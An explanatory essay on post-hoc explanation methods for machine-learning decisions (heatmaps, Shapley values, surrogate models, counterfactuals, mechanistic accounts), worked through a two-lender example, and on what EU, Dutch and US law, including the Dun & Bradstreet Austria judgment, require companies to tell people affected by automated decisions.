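# Mechanistic and heatmap explanations of AI decisions: what regulators and courts can reasonably require

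## What a heatmap, a surrogate model and a mechanistic account each say about a decision

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to explain the outputs of machine-learning models in terms people can understand. A machine-learning model is a formula whose numbers are set using past data. A bank, for example, can adjust a formula until it predicts the defaults in its records of old loans, then apply it to new applicants. Some of these formulas are short, but a deep neural network passes its input through many layers of simple computing units, and its internal state can run to millions of interconnected variables, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) note in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*.

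When a network like that turns down a loan or flags a scan, the explanation has to come from elsewhere, usually from a second procedure run after training. Researchers call the result a post-hoc explanation. The term covers very different calculations. One procedure colours the pixels of an image, another scores the facts on an application form, and another fits a small formula that approximates the network. Each supports different conclusions about the model, and the differences are easiest to see in an example small enough to check by hand.

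### Two lenders

Two competing lenders each use a model that checks an applicant for two flags. Flag A means short employment and flag B means a recent move. The both-flags lender's model outputs a risk of 1 if the applicant has both flags and 0 otherwise. The points lender's model adds 0.5 to the risk for each flag. Both lenders refuse anyone whose risk is 0.5 or more.

| Applicant's flags | Both-flags lender | Points lender |
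|---|---|---|
| Neither | risk 0, accepts | risk 0, accepts |
| A only | risk 0, accepts | risk 0.5, refuses |
| B only | risk 0, accepts | risk 0.5, refuses |
| Both | risk 1, refuses | risk 1, refuses |

The two lenders assign the same risk to an applicant with both flags, and both refuse her. If she then stays at her address long enough to clear flag B, the both-flags lender accepts her but the points lender still refuses her.

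Either formula, when printed out, is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow the calculation directly. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes such models as constrained in form, such as a short rule list. Rudin values the ones with few variables because a reader can see how the variables act jointly, which is where the two lenders differ. An interpretable model needs no second procedure to explain it, since the model is the explanation. What follows assumes instead that each formula sits inside a network too large to read, and that the applicant with both flags wants to know why the lender refused her.

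### Heatmaps

A heatmap, or saliency map, is a picture of the input with the most important parts highlighted. In the version that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed for image classifiers, importance means sensitivity. If the score for a class were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each pixel's weight would be its importance. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum, but close to any one image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

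$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score for class $c$, and $w$ holds its derivative with respect to each pixel. The map shows the absolute value of each derivative, or the largest of the three channels' absolute values for a colour image. A small change to a bright pixel would therefore change the score a lot. This applies only to small changes to one particular image, so the map doesn't show what the score would be if the pixel's content were removed.

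Maps of single pixels tend to be noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) remarks, and the most familiar heatmaps come from a coarser method, Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced. It works on the network's last convolutional layer. By that depth the network has turned the image into a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the derivative of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every grid $A^k$, averages the derivatives over each grid's $Z$ cells to get one weight per grid, adds up the grids in those proportions, and sets negative totals to zero:

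$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the heatmap is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over the photograph. The highlighted regions are meant to be those that raised the score for a given class. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" each highlighted the right animal, whereas two older pixel-level methods gave nearly the same picture for both classes.

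A heatmap gives a location and stops there. Rudin shows an image of a Siberian husky whose maps for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" look essentially alike; a viewer learns which part of the image counted and nothing about what the network computed from it. (Whether the highlighted parts even are the ones that counted is a matter for experiment, and a later section covers the tests.)

The lender example has the same gap. The both-flags model can be written as the product A × B, which gives the same output in all four cases. For an applicant with both flags, the derivative with respect to each flag is 1 for this model and 0.5 for the points lender's. Each heatmap, drawn over the application form and scaled to its brightest box, shows the same two boxes equally lit. Someone who had the raw derivatives and knew how to use them would be better able to tell the lenders apart than someone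 with only the heatmaps. But that advantage depends on the choice of formula. A different formula with the same four outputs, one that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere.

### Shapley values

A heatmap is one kind of feature attribution, which gives each input a number measuring how much that input contributed to one output. For tabular data such as loan applications, the best-known attribution method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In SHAP, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff.

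In words: start with no features known, bring them in one at a time, and note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives. Do this for every possible order of arrival and average the changes. In symbols,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\Big[f_{S\cup\{i\}}(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - f_S(x_S)\Big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of them without $i$, and the bracket is the change in output when $i$ joins that group. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

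For the applicant with both flags, a feature that has not yet arrived counts as "no flag". At the both-flags lender, the risk stays at 0 if flag A arrives first and rises from 0 to 1 if it arrives second. Each order has weight one half, so $\phi_A = 0.5$, and by symmetry $\phi_B = 0.5$. At the points lender, each flag adds 0.5 in either order, so both values are again 0.5.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three properties: the values add up to the output being explained, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when its contribution grows or stays the same. Two models that treat the applicant differently can still satisfy all three with the same, correctly calculated values. Enouen and Liu (2025) explain why in *InstaSHAP*. Any model's output splits into parts that belong to single features and parts that belong to features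 in combination, and the Shapley value divides each combined part equally among its features. At the both-flags lender, the entire risk is a combined part, so each flag gets half. The points lender has no combined part. The resulting values don't show whether the risk came from single features or from a combination.

*Shapley Sets* (2023) gives a slightly larger example. It takes the function $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$, with independent features that average zero, and an input of (1, 1, 1). All three features receive the same Shapley value, although changing $X_2$ or $X_3$ moves the output twice as far as changing $X_1$ by the same amount. The paper concludes that equal values make sense as shares in the prediction but are misleading as a guide to what a change would do. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) likewise finds that Shapley values suit additive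 models, where effects add up, but are conceptually limited for other models.

The analyst must also decide what value stands in for an "absent" feature, because the model needs a value in every box. Enouen and Liu list three common options: a fixed reference value (the baseline, as above), draws from the population at large, or draws from people who resemble the applicant in the features already known. This choice changes the numbers. Suppose half of all applicants have each flag, independently of the other, and the analyst averages over them instead of using "no flag". The values become 0.375 for each flag at the both-flags lender and 0.25 for each at the points lender. The two lenders' figures now differ, but the flags still tie at each lender, and nobody could work out from "0.375 and 0.375" that clearing one flag would be enough.

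### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one. LIME, the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a separate surrogate around each decision. It makes many variants of the case by deleting parts of it (words from a text, patches from an image), runs the original model on every variant, gives the variants closest to the real case the most weight, and fits a short weighted sum to the outputs. Formally it looks for the surrogate $g$ that minimises

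$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the model $f$ among neighbours weighted by closeness $\pi_x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The claim is local. Near this case, the model behaves roughly like this sum.

Give the both-flags lender's four possible cases equal weight, and the best-fitting sum is

$$-0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B$$

For the applicant with both flags, the surrogate predicts 0.75 where the model outputs 1, and for someone with neither flag it predicts a risk below zero. It is off by 0.25 in every case. But at a cut-off of 0.5 it reproduces all four decisions, so an analyst who checks only decisions would report perfect agreement. The weights on the flags are again 0.5 and 0.5, the same as in the points lender's formula. The two formulas differ only in the constant, which a list of the main factors leaves out.

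The fit also depends on how narrow the neighbourhood is. If the analyst narrows it until the distant case with no flags hardly affects the fit, the surrogate approaches $-1 + A + B$. This is exactly right for the applicant and for anyone one flag away from her, and its weights differ from the points lender's. So whether the surrogate's weights differ between the two companies depends on a setting that the recipient of the explanation never sees. Lundberg and Lee observe that LIME picks such settings heuristically, though Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the software can estimate the misfit and show it to the user.

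A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while relying on different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it gave weight to race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that a surrogate could give weight to race even if COMPAS never used it, because race correlates with age and criminal history in the data. She prefers to call such models summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

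### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues proposed to leave the inside of the model alone and state what would have had to differ for the decision to change. Their example is an applicant whom a lender refuses on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. To find such a statement, a computer searches for an alternative applicant $x'$ who gets the desired output $y'$ and otherwise stays as near as possible to the real one, $x$:

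$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term pushes towards the desired output and the second measures the distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies in the data. They also suggest a distance measure that favours changing one or two features over changing all of them slightly, because the result is easier to communicate and understand.

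The counterfactual for the applicant with both flags differs between the two lenders. The both-flags lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had either not moved recently or been employed longer. The points lender would have approved it only with both changes. The counterfactual thus distinguishes two models that Shapley values could not, and it required only the ability to run the model on altered applications.

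A counterfactual can also leave out factors that mattered. An applicant who is told only that she was refused the loan because of her recent move will not learn that her short employment mattered just as much. In a test on law-school data, Wachter and colleagues found counterfactuals that changed black students' race to white, but none that changed white students' race. They conclude that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Several counterfactuals are better than one. With two flags, the analyst can try all four combinations, but with thirty flags there are more than a billion.

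### Mechanistic accounts

A mechanistic account describes the internal parts of a model and how they cause its output. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* takes the idea from the new mechanists, a school in the philosophy of science that often explains a phenomenon by identifying the parts of the mechanism behind it, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the result. The researcher breaks the system into candidate parts (decomposition), works out which part carries out which operation (localisation), and may then rebuild the behaviour from the parts to test the explanation (recomposition). In neural networks, the parts tend to be circuits, which are subsets of components and connections that together carry out one behaviour. Single neurons seldom serve as the parts because they tend to mean little on their own. Rabiza's main example from image recognition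 is a circuit in which simple edge filters combine into lines and then into curve detectors. He accepts that heatmaps can help to find such parts, but they may not amount to a mechanistic explanation by themselves.

Suppose the both-flags lender's network contains a unit that adds the two flags, subtracts 1 and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The mechanistic account is that this unit is active only when both flags are present and is the only source of the risk. An analyst can check this by forcing the unit to zero, which lowers the risk for an applicant with both flags from 1 to 0. In the points lender's network, each flag has its own route to the output, and blocking one route leaves that applicant with a risk of 0.5. The two accounts therefore differ on what matters to the applicant, which is whether clearing one flag would remove the risk or only halve it.

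She could have learned that much more easily from a counterfactual. The mechanistic account also gives a reason to expect the pattern to hold, or fail, in untested cases. Another network might take the larger of "A missing" and "B missing" and subtract it from 1. It matches the both-flags lender on all four possible applicants, so every counterfactual is the same too. But if the lender replaced its yes-or-no flags with graded ones and scored an applicant 0.6 on each, the unit that adds and subtracts would give a risk of 0.2, and the lender would accept. The other network would give 0.6, and the lender would refuse. Someone who knew how both networks worked internally could have predicted this difference. The account has to be right, though, and that is much harder to establish in a network of realistic size than in one with a single unit.

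### Faithful, plausible, and for whom

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. An officer at the both-flags lender might readily believe that short employment was the main reason for the refusal. That explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because the recent move was equally necessary. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with an explanation that she takes for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing she could be given.

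So asking people whether an explanation seems good measures only its plausibility. Even if explanations improve people's work, that is little evidence that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the better-looking explanations accompany correct outputs, yet every explanation would be false. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that when a model is called interpretable, that claim should be verified like any other. They think perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable and prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness. Ribeiro and colleagues had already acknowledged that an explanation is rarely fully faithful unless it is the complete model. A number can also be faithful under one reading and not another. For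 example, "0.5 and 0.5" is correct as a division of the applicant's risk but wrong as advice about what one change would achieve.

An explanation of one decision, called a local explanation, also differs from a global explanation, which covers the whole model. "The lender refused you because you had both flags" is local, while "it refuses only people with both flags" is global. A reader who sees enough local explanations can learn something about the model as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted it. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, three did, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

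Neither sort of explanation justifies a decision. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists justification and persuasion, along with teaching and assigning blame, among the purposes for which people explain things to each other, and for that reason treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue. A perfect account of the both-flags model would establish that the lender refuses people who have both recently moved and recently changed jobs, but not whether such people default more often, which is an empirical question, or whether a lender ought to hold a house move against anyone, which is a question of law and fairness.

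Which explanation is useful therefore depends on who needs it. The usual audiences are the affected person, the professional who uses the system, the supervisor and the court. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to European law. A company director who acts on a model's recommendation remains responsible for the decision, and so needs to know enough about the particular case to check whether the output is plausible. A doctor using a diagnostic model is in much the same position. A supervisor judging whether a product is safe needs to understand the model as a whole, so Fresz and colleagues pair that task with global explanations. In court, the explanation needed depends on the question in dispute, and they think any type could be useful in criminal litigation. For the affected person, Wachter and colleagues name three aims,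 which are to understand the decision, to have grounds to contest it, and to know what to change to get a different result. For an applicant with both flags, "0.5 and 0.5" helps a little with understanding the decision but not at all with knowing what to change.

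## What people affected by an automated decision are entitled to be told

What the applicant with both flags can demand from the lender depends mostly on where she lives. In the European Union, her rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 add a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

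None of those articles contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, and recitals introduce an EU law and guide its interpretation but are not binding by themselves. Lawyers therefore argued for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to have an individual decision explained. *A Procedural Sedative* (2025) counts that right among the most important remedies individuals have for contesting AI. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, confirmed the right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case that began with a phone contract.

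### The ten-euro contract

A mobile operator in Austria refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman whom the judgment calls CK. It did so because an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more than it already had.

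The information D&B had given CK contradicted the decision it was supposed to explain. D&B had sent her a score, which showed very good credit standing, and had stated that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". But the profiling behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay even €10 a month.

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that D&B had infringed the GDPR. The remark about equal weighting did not enable CK to understand how D&B had arrived at a prediction about her behaviour. The ruling became final, D&B sent nothing more, and the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, declined to act because it thought D&B had done enough. CK challenged the council before the Administrative Court in Vienna. That court now had to spell out what D&B must hand over, and it appointed an expert, who listed a minimum:

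- the personal data that D&B had turned into factors, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that CK had received on each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted D&B to supply a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's. With this list, the formula and her own values, CK could check whether D&B really used the rule it described. The list would also have exposed information about other people, but the Vienna court thought a company could send out false information unnoticed, because nobody could verify what it said without disclosure on this scale. In February 2022 the court put a long series of questions to the Court of Justice.

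### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the national court to apply it, so its judgment of 27 February 2025 contains no order telling D&B which documents to send. It sets out what Article 15 requires. (That D&B owed anything at all, although the phone operator made the refusal, reflects the Court's *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, under which a credit score can itself be the automated decision if another company relies on it heavily.)

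The court reasoned that the GDPR gives a person the right to contest a decision, and that she cannot usefully do so without understanding the reasons for it. It therefore recognised, in paragraph 57, a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism behind the decision functioned and of its result. Nothing in the judgment suggests that the judges used "mechanism" to mean circuits inside a neural network. In paragraph 58, they described what must be explained as the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile.

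The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so under paragraph 59 a company can't satisfy the duty by sending a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step in detail. Under paragraph 60, the GDPR does not necessarily require the company to disclose the full algorithm. The formula on the expert's list is therefore not enough by itself, and the company does not always have to provide it. Under paragraph 61, the person must at least be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, and the company is not excused from explaining a decision because its model is complex.

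The Court makes its only concrete suggestion in paragraph 62. For profiling like D&B's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed, but somewhat broader, because a company could also provide a small table showing how the score moves as one fact changes. Either would tell the applicant with both flags whether clearing one would have been enough. The Court offered this as one possibility among others and left the choice to the national judges.

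At the end of their reasoning, the judges separated two problems with D&B's contradictory score. If CK had never received the profile that the operator acted on, she could obtain it through her ordinary right of access to her data (paragraph 64). But the gap between the favourable result from "equal weighting" and the unfavourable result of the actual profiling concerns the logic involved. D&B must therefore explain the procedure and principles that produced the actual result (paragraph 65). The judges' formal answer, in paragraph 66, nearly repeats the wording of paragraph 58.

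Under the judgment, a company that believes an explanation would reveal its trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see (paragraphs 74 and 76). An Austrian statute generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The judgment holds that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance (paragraph 75).

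One of the Vienna court's questions was whether information is meaningful only if the person can determine from it that the decision rested on what the company described. The Court of Justice did not answer this directly. It replied that people can use their right of access to check whether their personal data are correct (paragraph 63), but it did not require that CK be able to check the explanation. She is entitled to an account of what D&B actually did, and under this judgment she has to rely on a court or an authority to determine whether she received one. Article 58 gives supervisory authorities the power to obtain all the information they need.

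### Whether a surrogate describes the procedure "actually applied"

The judgment does not mention surrogate models, SHAP or LIME, but D&B's letter raised the same problem as surrogates do. The letter described a calculation with equal weights, while a different calculation had decided the case. A surrogate fitted to a lender's network is also a second calculation. If the network refuses an applicant whom the surrogate would have accepted, and the lender sends her the surrogate's weights, the lender is in D&B's position and paragraph 65 covers it.

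The surrogate will usually agree with the model about the person in question, which makes the answer less obvious. On a literal reading, an explanation based on the surrogate still fails, because the lender never applied the surrogate to anybody and so describing it does not describe the procedure actually applied. But the Court of Justice also refused to accept the full formula or the full list of steps. Every acceptable explanation must therefore leave something out, and the word "principles" allows for some summary. One reading that fits both parts of the judgment is that a company may use a surrogate to work out what to tell the person, provided each statement is true of the model that made the decision.

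The surrogate fitted to the both-flags lender in the earlier example, $-0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B$, shows how this would work. An analyst could draw at least three statements from it for the applicant with both flags:

1. The lender used both flags. This is true of the model.
2. Clearing either flag would have changed the refusal to an acceptance. This is also true.
3. Each flag adds 0.5 to an applicant's risk. This is false, because at this lender one flag alone adds nothing.

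All three come from the same surrogate, which reproduces all four of the lender's decisions. Its overall agreement with the model therefore doesn't show whether a particular sentence in the letter is accurate. The lender can check that here by running the real model on altered applications, without examining the network's internals.

Paragraph 61 poses another problem for surrogates, because the explanation must let people understand which of their data the company used. Rudin's point about COMPAS applies here, since a letter that copied the surrogate's factors could name data that played no part in the decision. It could also omit data that did play a part, if two inputs are correlated and the surrogate gives all the weight to one of them.

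The judgment requires an accurate explanation. Otherwise the words "actually applied" would be redundant, and D&B could have left its equal-weighting story uncorrected. There is some support for a less strict reading, under which people have a right to an explanation but no guarantee that it is accurate. The Court left the question on verification unanswered, and it emphasised concise and accessible form, which recipients can judge for themselves, unlike accuracy. The stronger criticism is that the Court left open what test an authority should use to decide whether an explanation is true.

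Accuracy isn't sufficient either. The applicant with both flags would learn from the Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5 that the two facts had equal weight, which is about as informative as the sentence the Austrian court found inadequate in 2019.

### The Dutch authority's draft guidance

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has made the most detailed attempt so far to turn the judgment into instructions. It consulted on 31 pages of draft guidance from 21 April to 26 May 2026. The authority planned to publish the guidance later that year, according to *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, CPDP's programme entry for a workshop the authority held at a privacy conference in May. The draft does not bind any court, but it indicates how the authority is likely to read the law when it receives a complaint.

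Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for deactivating drivers' accounts by software alone and for telling drivers too little about it. Uber has appealed.

The authority distinguishes between general and specific explanations. A company gives everyone the general explanation, normally before any decision, for instance in the privacy statement beside an application form. It covers the categories of data and the aggregate weighting of the factors. The specific explanation covers a decision about one person, who has to ask for it. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), it should contain the personal data that served as factors, the essential elements of the algorithm (including the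 weights in this decision and intermediate steps such as scores), and the relationship between the data and the outcome. The company has one month to respond, with up to two more for complex requests, according to PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing news site.

How well a company can do this depends on its model, and the authority places models on a scale.

| Position on the scale | Examples | Prospects for an explanation |
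|---|---|---|
| Insightful | a few rules, a small regression, a small decision tree | people can follow the steps directly |
| Can be made transparent | many rules, regressions with many variables, large trees, some neural networks (in part) | possible with extra techniques, which may need supplementing |
| Opaque | non-linear, non-monotone systems, often with many factors, such as large neural networks | no adequate technique yet |

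Its example of an insightful model predicts house prices in Groningen as €100,000 plus €5,000 for every square metre. Such a model is easy to explain because it is linear (equal changes in the input produce equal changes in the output), it is monotone (more floor space never lowers the price), and few factors interact. These properties suggest that a model is easy to explain, but they aren't required. The both-flags lender's rule isn't linear, since the effect of one flag depends on the other, but anyone can understand it in a sentence. In small decision trees, which the authority itself lists as insightful, the effect of one factor often depends on another too.

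The authority describes two families of technique for the middle of the scale: factor weighting, for which it names SHAP and LIME, and counterfactual explanation. PPC Land reports that the authority relies on an interdisciplinary study which found that no available technique yet explains a decision completely enough for the individual to check it. A company may have to supplement the output of these techniques with further information. The authority therefore allows SHAP values as part of an answer but does not treat them as sufficient for compliance.

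The data protection authority sees no adequate technique at present for explaining opaque models. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) concludes that organisations that use such models to make decisions are unlikely to meet their duties under the GDPR. The authority wants a company to establish whether it will be able to explain an opaque model's automated decisions before deploying it. This goes further than what the Court of Justice explicitly said, but it follows naturally from paragraph 61 of its judgment. If complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining a decision, and no one knows how to explain a certain model, then the company shouldn't let that model decide alone.

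The boundary between the second and third positions is hard to draw, and neural networks fall on both sides of it. The availability of a tool can't settle where a model belongs, because SHAP and LIME produce numbers for practically any model, including opaque ones. The boundary must depend on whether those numbers are faithful enough to the model, and the scale provides no test for that. Until someone supplies one, a company has an incentive to place its network in the middle position.

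The authority also rejects the easiest kind of explanation to obtain, which is a language model's own account of why it gave its answer. It reasons that the model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training, and cites a 2024 academic paper to the same effect. For example, a model asked for the square root of 9 may answer "3" and add that 3 times 3 is 9. This justifies the answer but doesn't show how the system produced it. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, such an explanation may be plausible, and even correct about the arithmetic, without being faithful.

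Much of the rest concerns wording. The authority cites an Amsterdam court that found "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation. In its bad example, a bank tells a customer that he scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". In its better one, the bank says that it rejected the application and that the amount requested had the most significant impact. The second explanation is easier to understand, but it omits the figure the customer would probably want, the amount the bank would have lent him.

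The authority also describes a case from Finland in which a man asked why a system had automatically rejected his loan application. He learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. A list of the main factors might also have included sex and language, but from this one-sentence comparison he learned that both had counted against him, which gave him the basis for a discrimination complaint.

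The authority follows the Court on trade secrets. A company may limit an explanation to protect a genuine secret or to stop people gaming the system, but a general worry about either isn't enough. It may never withhold everything, and it must tell the person that it has limited the explanation and why.

### Decisions in which a human takes part

Article 22 covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, and this is its largest gap. A lender may still be covered if an employee signs off every refusal. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* warns that a nominal review or routine approval of the system's recommendation is unlikely to exempt a decision. But if a loan officer really considers each case, Article 22 doesn't protect her applicants, even if she gives the model's score heavy weight.

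The EU's AI Act partly fills the gap. The European Commission's original proposal placed duties on the companies that build and use AI systems but gave no individual rights to the people affected. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) recounts that the version the European Parliament approved in 2024 added some, including a right to an explanation of individual decisions. This right, set out in Article 86, applies when a deployer (an organisation using the system) bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the system played in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

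Hogeschool Utrecht's *Handreiking voor interface design van uitlegbare AI* (2025), a Dutch guide for interface designers, says the Article 86 right arises when a decision rests *mainly* on AI. That word comes from a recital, and the article requires only that the decision be taken on the basis of the system's output. Under either wording, the right still applies when a human makes the decision. Annex III includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, so both lenders in the example are covered. It generally doesn't include medical devices, which count as high-risk by another route, so a patient whose scan an AI system has flagged would normally have no claim under Article 86. The article also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

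Article 86 gives her a narrower entitlement than CK won. "The role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" could mean only that the officer received a score and gave it a certain weight. The words do not clearly cover how the system produced the score. Courts may interpret "meaningful" as the Court of Justice did in the GDPR, since the purpose of letting people contest a decision is much the same, but nothing in the article requires them to.

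Two other parts of the Act cover information that the affected person never sees. Article 13 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions for use must be correct and clear and, where applicable, describe what the system can offer to help explain its output. Annex IV lists the technical documentation that providers must keep for the authorities, including the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them. A supervisor could use this documentation to check a lender's explanation to an applicant. Neither provision prescribes a method, so a provider may offer heatmaps, SHAP values or a model that people can read directly.

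EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk regime in 2026. Article 13 and Annex IV are among the requirements that, according to the National Law Review, will not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a later chapter of the Act, whose general starting date was 2 August 2026, so an applicant could argue that she already has the right. A lender could answer that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that high-risk status has no legal effect until the postponed rules apply. Even if she has the right, the lender may have little to tell her until the provider has a duty to supply explanatory information.

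The new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a more direct right to an explanation. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, consumers can demand a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. These rights mostly repeat those in the GDPR, but the word "involves" extends them to decisions made by a loan officer who uses a score, as well as fully automated ones.

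The Digital Omnibus, a package of EU proposals from November 2025, would change the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, including Article 22. PPC Land reports that the Dutch government objected to some of the amendments because they went beyond simplification and threatened core principles of data protection, and that negotiations were still contested in April 2026. The United Kingdom has already loosened its own version of the rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. According to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), the Act lets a company justify automated decisions by its legitimate interests, which EU law does not allow, but still requires it to give people information about the decisions and a way to contest them before a human.

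### Principal reasons in the United States

The United States has no general counterpart to the GDPR right. Its oldest rule of this kind applies to credit and predates modern machine learning by decades. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a creditor that refuses credit to give the applicant an adverse action notice with the specific, principal reasons, or to tell her that she can request them. The rule applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. It isn't enough for the creditor to say that she failed to reach the required score or that it refused her because of its internal policies.

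The official commentary on the regulation says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The creditor may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would not understand how it relates to creditworthiness. The required disclosure is still limited. The commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it says the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the creditor can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence".

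The two lenders could send the applicant the same notice, naming length of employment and length of residence. Both notices would be accurate and presumably lawful, but she would still not know whether clearing one flag would have been enough for approval. Regulation B requires lenders to state accurately which factors counted, with almost no requirement to explain how those factors worked together.

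Even ranking the reasons involves a choice. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for a scoring system. The creditor can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among all applicants, or with the average among applicants who only just passed. Suppose an applicant has 10 points for employment and 10 for residence. If all applicants average 30 and 20, employment is her main shortfall, by 20 points to 10. If those who just passed average 15 and 25, residence comes first, by 15 points to 5. Both lists would comply with the regulation. Shapley values also depend on the choice of baseline, and regulators were dealing with that choice long before SHAP existed. The commentary permits other methods that give substantially similar results, so attributions may qualify. Studies discussed later examine how good the resulting notices are.

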